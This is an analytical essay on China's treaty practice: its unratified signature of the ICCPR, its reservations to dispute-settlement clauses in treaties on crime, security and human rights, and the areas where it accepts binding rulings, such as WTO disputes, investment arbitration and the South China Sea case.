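Before its first Universal Periodic Review in February 2009, China reported that it was carrying out legislative, judicial and administrative reforms to create the conditions for "early ratification". It then accepted all of a group of recommendations on the subject, according to Human Rights Without Frontiers' *China's Universal Periodic Review* (2009). Sweden's asked China to create those conditions, while others simply asked it to ratify.

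More than 30 states raised ratification at the 2013 review, making it the most common topic, according to Human Rights in China's *UN Treaty Bodies and China*. China's own report for that review still mentioned reforms in preparation for ratifying, but no longer called the ratification "early". This time China decided which recommendations to accept by how much they would commit it to. It agreed to "consider ratifying" and to "take steps", but refused to ratify or to set the legislative timetable that Britain wanted. Some recommendations it accepted differed little from ones it refused. UPR Info's *Responses to Recommendations & Voluntary Pledges* (2014) shows China accepting New Zealand's request to move towards ratification "at the earliest possible date" while declining Norway's to do so "in the near future". China explained that it was actively preparing to ratify but could not set a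 specific timetable.

After its third review, in November 2018, China said it was still "making preparations for ratification", but that the date would now depend on whether "relevant conditions in China" were in place, according to its replies in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2019). It rejected a Czech request for a clear timeline before the next review but accepted vaguer requests. China had refused Namibia's 2013 request to ratify. In 2018 Namibia asked it to continue taking steps in preparation, according to a draft report from the UN Human Rights Council, and China accepted.

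For the latest review, in January 2024, the mainland part of China's national report did not mention ratifying the covenant. It listed 51 new laws since the last review and three treaties China had joined in that time, two of them on forced labour. That May, China gave a single answer to 13 of the review's recommendations, saying that when it would ratify "the treaties", which it did not name, depended on when the relevant conditions were in place. In that answer, China no longer said it was preparing to ratify. But it listed these recommendations as "noted" rather than among the 98 it rejected, so it has not ruled ratification out.

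Some of the smaller shifts may come from translation. The disappearance of any reference to preparations is harder to explain that way, and it is consistent with Human Rights Watch's *Submission to the Universal Periodic Review of China* (2018), which had already reported that the government had taken no action toward ratifying.

### The covenant in Hong Kong and Macao

China already has duties under the covenant in Hong Kong and Macao. Britain had applied the covenant to Hong Kong, and Portugal to Macao. Each city's Basic Law, its local constitution, allows treaties that China has not joined to continue there. On 20 June 1997 China notified the UN Secretary-General that the covenant's provisions "as applied to Hong Kong" would remain in force after the handover on 1 July, according to *Reservations and Declarations*. It sent a similar notice about Macao in December 1999 and said that it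 would assume the international rights and obligations of a party to the covenant there. In both cities the covenant takes effect through local legislation.

Portugal had not applied the covenant to Macao in full. It had exempted the rules on how Macao's elected bodies are composed and chosen from Article 25(b), on elections, and had excluded provisions on entry and expulsion. A government can therefore accept most of the covenant for a territory while keeping an electoral system that doesn't comply with it.

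Hong Kong reports separately to the Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that monitors the covenant. The committee examined Hong Kong's third report in March 2013, and Hong Kong sent a follow-up a year later (UN Human Rights Committee, *Report of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region on its follow-up*, 2014). Hong Kong and Macau also write their own chapters of China's reports to the Universal Periodic Review. In the 2023 chapters, each said it takes part in reviews under the human rights covenants "pursuant to arrangement by the Central Government".

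The arrangement did not stop Beijing from imposing a national security law on Hong Kong in June 2020, or from changing the city's electoral system the next year so that only "patriots" would govern. China said in 2024 that the drafters of the security law had fully taken the covenant into account. It rejected recommendations on the law, saying that some were based on false information. China evidently doesn't think the covenant rules out strict security laws. If so, fear of losing the power to pass such laws on the mainland is a weaker reason for not ratifying than it first appears. However, ratification would also subject the mainland to regular examinations by the Human Rights Committee.

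### Has the signature made a difference?

Scholars disagree about whether China's signature has improved its law, helped it to deflect criticism, or done some of both.

The best case for a real effect comes from criminal procedure. Liu and colleagues describe the 1996 revision as largely an effort to conform to international human rights law, which prepared the way for China to sign the covenant. After the signature, the legislature that sat from 2003 to 2008 put another revision on its agenda as part of the ratification process, and this led to the 2012 reforms, which were modeled on the covenant. The 1996 revision is evidence that the covenant had influence, but because it came before the signature, only the later revision can be evidence that signing did. Liu and colleagues also find that the covenant's influence faded during the 2010s, and that domestic concerns, such as the large number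 of minor criminal cases, drove the 2018 revision.

The same article supplies much of the evidence for the opposite view. It lists delayed ratification among the techniques China uses to keep international rules out of its domestic law while appearing to conform to them. It calls the result a "veneer" that the government can point to when foreigners criticise it. It also notes that Chinese leaders used the rules on excluding evidence as public relations abroad, partly to answer concern about the long wait for ratification. The rules did change how some interrogators worked, though, so the reforms were not a sham.

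Lewis goes furthest, arguing that other governments should stop asking China to ratify and instead call on it to withdraw its signature. She gives three main reasons. First, China's treatment of civil and political rights has worsened since 2009, so its signature no longer expresses a real intention to be bound. Second, she thinks China is failing to meet even the limited duty of a signatory. Third, if China did join, it might weaken the covenant's standards by taking part in the bodies that interpret and monitor them.

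Lewis concedes that the proposal is unusual. Other countries cannot remove China from the list of signatories, so at most they could issue a joint statement. After signing the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, the United States announced in 2002 that it would not join, but few other states have done anything similar. China could sign again later if its politics changed.

Withdrawing the signature, as Lewis proposes, would mainly harm people in China who use it to argue for reform. In February 2013, 120 scholars, lawyers and journalists petitioned the legislature to ratify the covenant, and nearly 100 Shanghai residents sent a similar letter in July, according to Human Rights Watch. The authorities later detained several people involved, including the activists Guo Feixiong and Ding Jiaxi. Lewis accepts that the signature once helped such people justify their demands, but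 thinks it is now an illusion to hope that the leadership is listening. The detentions support her on that point. But withdrawal would also release China from its duty as a signatory, and it is hard to see what other governments would gain beyond a clearer record. Withdrawal would probably change nothing in Hong Kong and Macao, where the covenant applies because of the notices of 1997 and 1999.

### Conditions at home

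China, at least through its former negotiator, has linked its ratification of the test ban to the conduct of the United States. It has no such argument for the ICCPR. The United States ratified the covenant before China signed it, and the only conditions China mentions are domestic. China's duties under the covenant towards people in China would also stay the same if another state joined or left.

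Ratifying the covenant would also change much more than ratifying the test ban would, because the covenant is already in force. It would bind China on the mainland three months after China deposited its instrument of ratification. Withdrawing would be difficult, and Lewis writes that it may even be impossible. In 2013 Human Rights Watch was still urging the government to submit the covenant to the legislature, which the government had already done with the test ban.

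The conflict with domestic law is therefore the best explanation for the delay, but not a complete one. China could try to ratify with reservations, as it in effect did with the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, and Human Rights Watch feared in 1998 that it would. Reservations on elections, association and detention together would be much harder to defend as compatible with the treaty's object and purpose than that covenant's single statement on trade unions. But objections from other states would not by themselves have kept China out, so the fact that it has not tried suggests that the leadership is also reluctant to let an outside committee examine the mainland, or to give petitioners a binding text to cite. The reforms so far also suggest this. China has changed its law most on criminal procedure, where it could do so without loosening the Party's hold on power, and least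 on association and elections, where reform would have weakened that hold.

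## Which dispute settlement clauses does China reserve against?

In December 1972, a little over a year after taking over China's seat at the United Nations, the People's Republic of China told the Secretary-General that it did not recognise the Republic of China's declaration of 26 October 1946. In that declaration, the Republic of China, whose government later withdrew to Taiwan, had accepted the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction over all legal disputes with any state that did the same. The People's Republic has never made a declaration of its own.

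The Republic of China stood by its acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction until it lost China's seat at the United Nations. A British minister's written answer in Hansard (1968) lists China among 43 states, besides the United Kingdom, that had accepted it. In 1970 the Republic's delegate reminded the legal committee of the UN General Assembly that China had been the first to propose compulsory jurisdiction, at the 1944 Dumbarton Oaks conference, where the wartime allies planned the United Nations.

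Beijing could have ended the declaration by giving six months' notice, as the text allowed, but that would have implied that the declaration bound the People's Republic in the meantime. The refusal of 1972 was a decision about the Court in particular, since Beijing did not reject everything the old government had agreed to. In September 1972 it had said it would examine the treaties made before 1949 and decide which to recognise. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of multilateral treaties China takes part in, *中国参加国际公约情况一览表(1875-2003)* (2003), shows that in 1984 China recognised 13 labour conventions that the old government had ratified between 1930 and 1940. In 1993 it recognised the Hague conventions of 1899 and 1907 on settling disputes peacefully, which make arbitration available without obliging anyone to use it.

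That leaves the dispute clauses in individual treaties as the main way to bring China before the Court. According to Vermeer and Akande, states brought 40 cases on the basis of prior consent from 2000 to late 2019, and 19 of them relied at least partly on a clause in a treaty about a particular subject.

### The reservations

China's earliest reservation to a dispute clause on the ministry's list dates from April 1973, four months after the message about the Court. It was against Article 29 of the World Meteorological Organization's convention, which sends unsettled disputes to an arbitrator chosen by the ICJ's president. In 1979 China also reserved against Article 17 of the convention on the International Hydrographic Organization, which coordinates the charting of the seas. Disputes over weather stations or sea charts seem unlikely to threaten China's vital interests, so the practice began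 with treaties that carried little political risk.

From 1980, China joined a series of conventions on terrorism, crime, nuclear safety and human rights. The table gives the year China decided to join each treaty, sometimes a year before it deposited its instrument. "Arbitration, then ICJ" means the two-step procedure in the corruption convention. The last column shows whether the treaty expressly lets a state decline the clause.

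| Treaty | Article | Year | What China excluded | Express opt-out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft hijacking (1970) | 12(1) | 1980 | Arbitration, then ICJ | Yes |
| Sabotage of aircraft (1971) | 14(1) | 1980 | Arbitration, then ICJ | Yes |
| Discrimination against women | 29(1) | 1980 | Arbitration, then ICJ | Yes |
| Racial discrimination | 22 | 1981 | ICJ | No |
| Genocide | IX | 1983 | ICJ | No |
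| Crimes against diplomats and other protected persons | 13(1) | 1987 | Arbitration, then ICJ | Yes |
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | 11(2) | 1987 | Arbitration or ICJ | Yes |
| Assistance after nuclear accidents | 13(2) | 1987 | Arbitration or ICJ | Yes |
| Torture | 30(1) | 1988 | Arbitration, then ICJ | Yes |
| Protection of nuclear material | 17(2) | 1988 | Arbitration or ICJ | Yes |
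| Drug trafficking | 32(2) and (3) | 1989 | ICJ rulings and decisive advisory opinions | Yes |
| Safety of maritime navigation | 16(1) | 1991 | Arbitration, then ICJ | Yes |
| Hostage-taking | 16(1) | 1992 | Arbitration, then ICJ | Yes |
| Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties | 66 | 1997 | ICJ, arbitration and compulsory conciliation | No |
| Terrorist bombings | 20(1) | 2001 | Arbitration, then ICJ | Yes |
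| Organised crime | 35(2) | 2003 | Arbitration, then ICJ | Yes |
| Corruption | 66(2) | 2005 | Arbitration, then ICJ | Yes |
| Terrorist financing | 24(1) | 2006 | Arbitration, then ICJ | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 23(1) | 2010 | Arbitration, then ICJ | Yes |
| Unlawful acts against civil aviation (Beijing Convention) | 20(1) | 2022 | Arbitration, then ICJ | Yes |

The ministry's list is unreliable on its own as a guide to China's reservations. For example, it includes the reservation to the convention on discrimination against women but none to the genocide convention, for which the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists a reservation by China.

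In each case China excluded only the steps that another state could force on it. Most of these articles begin with negotiation, which China did not exclude. It also did not exclude the committee that reviews national reports under the convention on discrimination against women.

### The standard wording

China has used two wordings with the same effect. In 1981 it said that it "has reservations on the provisions of article 22" of the racial discrimination convention and would not be bound by that article, according to *China CERD Reservations and Declarations*. The wording it now usually uses omits the word "reservation". *China CAT Reservations and Declarations* records that China "does not consider itself bound by" the first paragraph of Article 30 of the torture convention. China gives no reason in either text.

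The NPC Standing Committee includes a reservation in its decision to ratify, before any other government sees the text. After the Committee's decision on the corruption convention in October 2005, the foreign ministry put the exclusion of Article 66(2) into the instrument it deposited with the UN Secretary-General in January 2006. The depositary then sends the text to the other parties, usually within weeks. For example, China deposited its accession to the racial discrimination convention on 29 December 1981, and the Secretary-General circulated the reservation on 13 January 1982.

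This order of events leaves other states little room to bargain. By the time they read the reservation, the Standing Committee of China's legislature has already made it part of the decision to join, and the ministry would have to go back to the Committee to change it. Anyone who wanted a different result would have to seek it during the treaty negotiations, or between China's signature and the Committee's vote.

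China announced both of its reservations to the torture convention much earlier, when it signed in December 1986. It confirmed them when it ratified in 1988, so other states had almost two years' notice.

### Reservations with and without an invitation

Seventeen of the twenty clauses in the table expressly allow states to opt out. The usual formula lets each state declare, when it signs or joins, that it does not consider itself bound by the paragraph on arbitration and the Court. China's standard wording copies this formula nearly word for word. The negotiators of those treaties had decided to let reluctant states join without accepting the clause rather than lose them as parties.

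For the remaining three, on genocide, racial discrimination and the law of treaties, China had to rely on the general rules about reservations.

The genocide convention has no provision on reservations. When the Soviet Union and its allies reserved against Article IX, other parties objected and the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for advice. In *Reservations to the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (1951), the Court held by seven votes to five that a state can be a party despite objections if its reservation is compatible with the convention's object and purpose. Hsu Mo, the Chinese judge, was among the dissenters who wanted to keep the older rule, under which a reservation needed every party's consent and a single objection could have kept China out in 1983.

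In 1966 the Netherlands declared reservations to Article IX of the Genocide Convention incompatible with the convention and said it would not regard as a party any state that "has made or which will make" one. That wording covered the reservation China made 17 years later, but it gave the Netherlands no way to bring China before the International Court of Justice.

The racial discrimination convention treats a reservation as incompatible if at least two-thirds of the parties object to it. Far fewer objected to China's reservation, so it stands.

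Article 66 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers disputes over whether a treaty is invalid or has ended. If one side argues that a treaty conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule such as the ban on genocide from which no treaty may depart, either side can take the question to the ICJ. For most other grounds, such as fraud or a fundamental change of circumstances, either side can start conciliation, which is not binding. China reserved against the whole article, including conciliation.

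When the Netherlands acceded in 1985, it attached a standing objection that applies to any state that excludes Article 66. It regards the article as inseparable from the rules on invalidity and termination that the article serves, so it considers that those rules do not apply as treaty law between itself and such a state. China loses little, because it can still invoke most of the same rules as customary law. The objection still shows that other parties can make a substantive benefit depend on accepting the dispute clause, though they rarely try.

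### How consistent is the practice?

China reserved against all twenty clauses in the table. But the table is weighted towards crime, security and human rights, the fields in which China's reservations are best known. A fair measure of how often China reserves has to include other treaties whose dispute settlement clauses bind every party by default but can be excluded.

The count should include five more reservations. Two are the reservations on meteorology and hydrography. Two others exclude clauses that send disputes to the ICJ: Article IV of the 1967 protocol on refugees, which China joined in 1982, and Article 28(1) of the Paris Convention on industrial property (patents and trademarks), which it joined in 1984. The fifth, made in 2014, excludes the dispute article of the International Anti-Corruption Academy's founding agreement.

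On the other side are three treaties for which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists no reservation to the dispute clause:

- the Berne Convention on copyright, which China joined in 1992 and which sends disputes to the ICJ unless a state opts out;
- the convention on investment disputes between states and foreign investors, ratified in 1993, whose Article 64 sends disputes between governments about the convention itself to the ICJ;
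- the convention on pollution from ships, joined in 1983, which provides for compulsory arbitration.

In total, China made reservations to 25 of the 28 clauses, or 89 percent. This figure is rough. The ministry may have left a reservation off its list, as it did with genocide, which would raise the rate, but a search of every shipping and technical treaty would probably find more clauses that China accepted, which would lower it. The difference between the two groups is large enough that such corrections would not erase it. China reserved against the clauses in the treaties on crime, security and human rights with no known exception, but accepted them in three of the eight other treaties. Subject matter cannot fully explain the pattern, since China excluded the Court for patents but apparently accepted it for copyright eight years later.

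The refugee treaties provide a cleaner comparison, because China joined the 1951 convention and the 1967 protocol on the same day, 24 September 1982, and both let either side take a dispute to the ICJ. China made a reservation to the protocol's clause, as the protocol allows. It also joined the convention, even though the convention forbids reservations to its clause. The count above leaves out the convention's clause because no state could have excluded it. Here, at least, China wanted the treaty more than it wanted to avoid the ICJ, though the risk was small because states have hardly ever sued each other over refugees.

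Some treaties let China avoid compulsory dispute settlement without a reservation. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General* (2026) lists separate optional protocols on compulsory settlement for the conventions on diplomatic and consular relations. China joined both conventions in the 1970s but not the protocols. The main environmental treaties, including those on climate change and biodiversity, have opt-in clauses, which need no reservation and so don't appear in the count of reservations. The law of the sea convention lets parties exclude only certain kinds of disputes, and China has used this option.

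China has withdrawn some reservations, but none of the withdrawals on the ministry's list concerns a dispute clause. In 1980 it withdrew part of its 1975 reservation on the privileges of embassy staff under the convention on diplomatic relations. In 2013 it withdrew a reservation that required contracts for the international sale of goods to be in writing. Chinese law had stopped requiring this for ordinary contracts in 1999, so the reservation no longer served a purpose. These cases show that Beijing reviews old reservations at least occasionally, but it has kept its oldest reservation to a dispute clause for 53 years.

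### An example: genocide

Under Article IX of the Genocide Convention, any party to a dispute about the convention's interpretation, application or fulfilment can take it to the ICJ. This includes disputes about a state's responsibility for genocide. In November 2019 The Gambia used Article IX to sue Myanmar over the treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Myanmar had made reservations to other articles but not to this one. Within three months the Court ordered Myanmar to take measures to protect the Rohingya while the case went on, and in 2022 it confirmed that The Gambia could sue even though none of the victims were Gambian.

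In January 2021, the US government accused China of genocide in Xinjiang, which China denies. If The Gambia had brought the same kind of case against China over Xinjiang, the Court would have lacked jurisdiction, because China's reservation removes the only basis for it in the convention. However strong the evidence, the Court could not have ruled on whether genocide had taken place, or on whether China had failed to prevent or punish it. It also could not have ordered interim measures, because it does so only where it appears to have jurisdiction.

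The reservation worked for Rwanda, which had the same one when the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued it in 2002. Congo argued that a reservation which shields a state from judgment on genocide defeats the purpose of the Genocide Convention. In 2006 the Court disagreed, because the reservation affected only the Court's jurisdiction and left Rwanda's duties unchanged, and it dismissed the case.

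China likewise still has a duty to prevent and punish genocide. Other states can raise a breach with the UN's political organs under Article VIII, which China has not reserved against, although China has a veto in the Security Council. The General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion on the convention without China's consent. The judges might decline if the request were in effect a lawsuit against China, and their opinion would not bind China in any case. National courts can also try individuals if they can get custody of them. But other governments have no procedure for obtaining a binding finding against the Chinese state and, by reciprocity, China has none for obtaining one against them.

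### The torture inquiry

In its second reservation to the torture convention, China declared that it "does not recognize the competence of the Committee against Torture" under Article 20, which covers investigations.

The committee consists of ten independent experts. Under Article 20 it can act if it receives reliable information with well-founded indications that a state is systematically practising torture. It first invites the state to cooperate and comment. It may then appoint one or more members to make a confidential inquiry, which can include a visit if the state agrees. The committee sends its findings to the state with comments or suggestions, and may later publish a summary in its annual report.

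Under Article 20, the experts can act without a claim from another government, but they cannot adjudicate, order anything or enter the country without permission. A state that accepts the article risks little more than an embarrassing summary. A dislike of binding judgments is the simplest explanation for China's other reservations, but it cannot fully explain this one. The refusal fits better with China's resistance to on-site inspections in the test ban talks, which also concerned who may gather evidence about what happens on Chinese territory.

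Article 28 of the torture convention lets a state reject the inquiry procedure when it signs or joins, and a state that says nothing has accepted it. Human Rights in China describes inquiries by UN human rights committees as depending on states' recognition of the committees' competence, and most of the other inquiry procedures do require a state to take a further step to accept them. For example, the procedures for the conventions on women, disabled people and children are in optional protocols, and China has joined none of the three. China has therefore avoided inquiries under all four treaties, but it needed to make a statement only for the torture convention.

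China submits periodic reports to the Committee against Torture, and its officials answer the experts' questions in public in Geneva. It accepts this kind of review, which is scheduled in advance and based on a report that China has written, but not inquiries that outsiders can start using their own information.

### The cybercrime convention

The newest test is the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. China supported the Russian initiative that led to the convention, and signed it on 25 October 2025, the day it opened for signature in Hanoi. Parties must criminalise acts such as breaking into computer systems, and help each other collect electronic evidence.

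Article 63 on disputes closely follows Article 66 of the corruption convention, with the same sequence of negotiation, arbitration and the ICJ. Paragraph 3 lets a state declare, when it signs or joins, that it is not bound by paragraph 2, which covers arbitration and the ICJ.

China's signature of the cybercrime convention did not commit it to Article 63. China excluded the equivalent clauses in the two conventions on which this one is modelled when it ratified them. It signed the organised crime convention in December 2000, and the Standing Committee approved it about 32 months later. It signed the corruption convention in December 2003, and approval took about 22 months. At the same pace, the committee would decide on the cybercrime convention between August 2027 and the middle of 2028.

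That decision would very likely exclude Article 63(2). China has used the opt-out in every comparable crime convention in the table, a practice that dates back to 1980. Disputes under this convention could also be more awkward than most, since governments regularly accuse each other of sheltering or employing hackers.

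## Where does China accept binding rulings, and what explains the line?

China has never been a party to a case at the ICJ. But at the World Trade Organization (WTO), it had taken part in 69 disputes by October 2021, 22 as complainant and 47 as respondent, according to *Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*. It has also signed trade and investment treaties that let other governments, and sometimes private companies, take it to arbitration without asking its permission each time. Its reservations to treaties on crime and human rights therefore don't mean it generally refuses to let outsiders judge its conduct.

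### Trade disputes at the WTO

WTO members cannot opt out of the organisation's dispute system. China resisted compulsory dispute settlement when it joined in 2001 but had to accept it as a condition of membership, according to *China's Evolving Approach to International Dispute Settlement* (Moynihan, 2017), a briefing for the think tank Chatham House.

A WTO member that thinks another has broken the rules first asks for consultations. If these fail, it asks for a panel of experts. The respondent can block the first request for a panel, but if the complainant asks again, the WTO sets one up unless every member, including the complainant, objects. The panel's report also takes effect unless every member objects. A losing member that does not comply must agree on compensation or face trade retaliation in proportion to the harm.

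Of China's 65 WTO disputes up to the end of 2019, 81.5 percent were with the United States or the European Union, according to CSIS's *World Trade Organization (WTO) Disputes*. That may be changing, as in 2025 China filed two complaints against India, its first WTO disputes with that country, according to *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026). China argued that Indian incentive schemes favoured domestic production, and asked a second time for a panel after complaining that India had proposed no concrete solutions, according to TWN. LexisNexis' *WTO establishes panel on India automotive incentives and receives US tax appeal* reports that the WTO has now established the panel.

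Moynihan finds that when China has lost, it has cooperated at each stage and generally complied. In August 2014, for example, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against China's limits on rare earth exports, and China scrapped the quotas at the start of 2015. It was slower to act on card payments. A panel ruled against it in 2012, but no American card network could clear domestic payments in China until 2020.

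Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, because the United States blocked new appointments. A losing government can now keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The United States did this in early 2026, in a case China had brought over tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act.

China has given up the same escape in its disputes with some other members. In April 2020 it joined the European Union and others in an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals between the participants and give a final award. China lost a case under this arrangement in July 2025, when the arbitrators partly reversed a panel and found that China's policy of letting its courts stop patent owners from suing abroad broke WTO rules. WTO members did not have to join the arrangement, and the United States and India stayed out. China's choice to join is therefore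 better evidence that it wants binding trade rulings than its acceptance of the main system in 2001, when it had no choice.

### Panels in trade agreements

China also accepts arbitration in trade agreements that it negotiates with one partner at a time. Its agreement with Belarus on services and investment, signed in August 2024, is a recent example. Chapter 9 of the agreement sets out the procedure:

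1. The complaining government sends a written request for consultations to a joint committee of the two countries, which must meet within 30 days.
2. If the dispute is still open 30 days after that meeting, or 60 days after the other side received the request, whichever comes first, the complainant can demand a tribunal.
3. Each side names one arbitrator within 15 days, and together they choose a chair within 30. If a seat stays empty, either side can ask the President of the ICJ to fill it.
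4. The tribunal issues a first report within 120 days of its formation. The two sides have 15 days to comment, and the final report follows within 30 days of the first. It binds both governments.
5. The loser must remove the offending measure at once or, if that is not practicable, within a reasonable period, normally no more than 15 months.
6. If it fails to do so, the two sides negotiate compensation. If they cannot agree within 20 days, the winner can give notice that it will suspend trade benefits of equivalent value. The loser can ask the tribunal to check the amount.

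Without extensions, a case would take about eight months from the first request to the final report. China could not stop it by refusing to name an arbitrator, because the ICJ's President would name one instead. In 1973 China made a reservation to the World Meteorological Organization's dispute clause, which gave the ICJ's President the same kind of role, but half a century later it agreed to that role in a treaty of its own making.

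Other agreements offer a choice of forum. Under the 2013 agreement with Switzerland, disputes that also fall under WTO rules can go either to the WTO or to arbitration. Moynihan adds that China accepted arbitration clauses in the founding agreements of two development banks, the New Development Bank and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. These clauses are weaker evidence than they seem. The Asian bank's clause covers disputes with a country that has left the bank, or with members once the bank is winding up. The bank's governing bodies settle ordinary disagreements about what the agreement means.

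### Claims by foreign investors

China has about 130 bilateral investment treaties, more than any country except Germany. Most of the early ones did not let a foreign company take the Chinese government to an international tribunal. When China joined the convention on investment disputes in 1993, it notified the World Bank's arbitration centre that it would consider submitting only disputes over compensation for expropriation and nationalisation.

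China's 1998 treaty with Barbados was the first to open a wide range of disputes to arbitration, and later treaties did the same. China has never withdrawn the 1993 notice. Chen Zhengjian, a legal scholar in Beijing, argues that the notice neither withdraws nor limits the consent China has given in its treaties, and that China's later treaty practice has offset any narrowing effect it might have had. By Chen's count, only seven of the convention's 154 parties had filed such a notice.

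Ansung Housing, a South Korean property developer, brought the first investor claim against China to reach a tribunal. The tribunal dismissed it in 2017 because the company had filed too late. Investment treaties also protect Chinese companies abroad, which gives China reasons to keep such tribunals available. The Chinese insurer Ping An, for example, brought a claim against Belgium under one of these treaties in 2012.

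China is more cautious about permanent courts. When it negotiated an investment agreement with the European Union, it did not agree to the EU's proposal for a standing investment court, according to Du's *Explaining China's approach to investor-state dispute settlement reform*. Du describes China's position on reform as open and still evolving.

### The law of the sea

China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea on 7 June 1996. The convention forbids reservations unless one of its articles allows them. If talks fail, either side can take most disputes to a court or tribunal. States can choose in advance among the ICJ, a specialised tribunal in Hamburg and two forms of arbitration. China has chosen none, so its disputes go to arbitration by default.

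Article 298 lets a state exclude certain subjects, and China did so on 25 August 2006. Its declaration, reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, says that China "does not accept any of the procedures" for any of the listed categories. These are:

- sea boundaries, and historic bays or titles;
- military activities, and some law enforcement connected with fishing and marine research;
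- disputes that the UN Security Council is handling.

China could have made this declaration in 1996 but waited ten years. A neighbour could have taken a boundary dispute to arbitration in that time, but none did. The exclusion is still incomplete. For boundary disputes that arose after the convention came into force, a state using Article 298 must still accept non-binding conciliation, unless the dispute also involves sovereignty over land. Article 298 also does not cover deep-sea mining, for which the convention provides a separate chamber with compulsory jurisdiction. Moynihan notes that China has a strong economic interest in seabed mining. China made written and oral submissions in the chamber's first advisory proceedings, in 2010, which were not a case against China.

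### The case brought by the Philippines

In January 2013 the Philippines started an arbitration over the South China Sea, and China refused to take part. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Renders Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2015), the case concerned "historic rights", the status of various rocks and reefs, the maritime zones they can generate and the lawfulness of certain Chinese actions.

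China set out its objections in its *Position Paper* of December 2014. It argued that the real subject was sovereignty over islands, which the convention does not cover, and that the Philippines had already agreed to settle the matter by negotiation. It said that even if the convention did apply, the dispute was an integral part of drawing a sea boundary, which China had excluded in 2006. The paper also appealed to "the freedom of every State to choose the means" of settling disputes.

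The tribunal in effect treated the paper as a pleading. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the tribunal held in October 2015 that China's absence did not deprive it of jurisdiction and that the Philippines had not abused the process by suing. Christopher (2015) reports in *Philippines v China* that the tribunal accepted jurisdiction over seven of the 15 claims and deferred the question of jurisdiction over the rest until it heard the merits. Together, the 2015 award and the final award of July 2016 dealt with China's objections as follows.

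**Sovereignty.** The Philippines had not asked who owned the islands, and the tribunal said it could answer the other questions without deciding this.

China argued that the dispute should be settled by negotiation, relying on a 2002 declaration with the countries of Southeast Asia. The tribunal held that the declaration was a political document and did not rule out arbitration.

Two states need a maritime boundary only where their zones overlap. The South China Sea tribunal held that a dispute about whether a reef generates a zone at all is not a dispute about boundaries. It then found that no feature in the Spratly Islands generates a 200-mile economic zone, so there was no overlap to divide in the areas at issue.

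The tribunal read "title" in the exclusion for historic titles to mean a claim to sovereignty over the water. It found that China claimed only rights to fish and minerals within its "nine-dash line", so the exclusion did not apply.

**Military activities.** China had said publicly that its island-building was for civilian purposes, and the tribunal accepted this and ruled on it. But the tribunal declined to rule on a standoff between Chinese and Philippine vessels at Second Thomas Shoal because it considered the standoff military.

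China's exclusions therefore removed only part of the case, and the tribunal could still hear most of it. On the merits, it found that China's claim to historic rights within the nine-dash line had no legal basis. Its reasoning on jurisdiction is defensible, because Article 298 lists the subjects a state may exclude and a tribunal has to decide what each one covers. But the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the Philippines had repackaged a territorial dispute to get around China's declaration.

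A day after the 2015 award, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it "null and void". China also rejected the 2016 award, and the ministry was still calling the arbitration "illegal" in April 2026 (*Director-General of the Department of Treaty and Law of the Foreign Ministry*, 2026). JIIA, a Japanese research institute, points out that other states had stayed away from cases before China did. But according to Moynihan, some Chinese lawyers had wanted to take part, if only so that the tribunal would hear China's arguments in full.

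### The high seas agreement

The case did not turn China entirely against the law of the sea's dispute system. China signed the UN agreement on marine life in the high seas on 20 September 2023, the day it opened for signature. The NPC Standing Committee approved it on 28 October 2025, according to Caixin's *China Ratifies U.N. High Seas Treaty* (2025), and China deposited its ratification on 15 December.

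Article 60 of the agreement (United Nations, 2023) applies the dispute procedures of the law of the sea convention. A state's exclusions under Article 298 of that convention carry over automatically unless it files a different declaration. Under Article 70 of the agreement, states can make only the reservations that the agreement expressly permits.

China used one permitted exception to exclude its use of genetic material collected before the agreement took effect for China. It also declared that the agreement could not affect its territorial sovereignty or maritime rights, and that the parties should make every effort to decide by consensus. Its statement, in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, contains no declaration on disputes, so the 2006 exclusions apply and all other disputes are subject to compulsory arbitration. If China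 failed to assess the environmental effects of a Chinese project on the high seas, another party could take it to a tribunal.

The drafters made this easier to accept. Under Article 60(9), the agreement gives no court or tribunal jurisdiction over a dispute that "necessarily involves the concurrent consideration" of whether an area lies within national jurisdiction, or a dispute about sovereignty over land. That wording rules out much of the approach the Philippines used, but only in cases under the new agreement, because the same paragraph leaves jurisdiction under the older convention unchanged.

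### Arms control

China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and ratified it in 1997. Article XXII forbids reservations to the convention's articles, yet China did not have to accept compulsory jurisdiction to join. Under Article XIV, parties consult each other about a dispute and can refer it to the ICJ only "by mutual consent". The CTBT also forbids reservations to its articles, and its Article VI has a nearly identical clause on disputes.

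The organisation that oversees each treaty can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it. It also receives complaints that a state is cheating and can arrange inspections, but a government accused of hiding weapons cannot be forced to defend itself in court.

Like other consent-based clauses, these two are not evidence of what China prefers. If the Chemical Weapons Convention had let one state sue another at the ICJ without its consent, China would have had to accept the court's jurisdiction or stay out of the treaty, and nobody knows which it would have chosen. When security treaties have included a compulsory clause with an opt-out, as those on nuclear material and nuclear terrorism do, China has opted out.

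### Does the subject of a treaty decide the matter?

Scholars often say that China accepts adjudication for economic and technical treaties but refuses it where sovereignty or security is at stake. Shan, Zhang and Su, in *China and International Dispute Resolution*, contrast China's conservative approach under general international law with its active use of the WTO and its acceptance of investor arbitration. Moynihan writes that China considers negotiation and conciliation the right way to settle disputes over its "core interests", which include territorial integrity. Chinese officials more often speak of consent. In a June 2016 joint declaration, China and Russia said that all means of settling disputes should be based on it.

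The table sets the policy against what China did.

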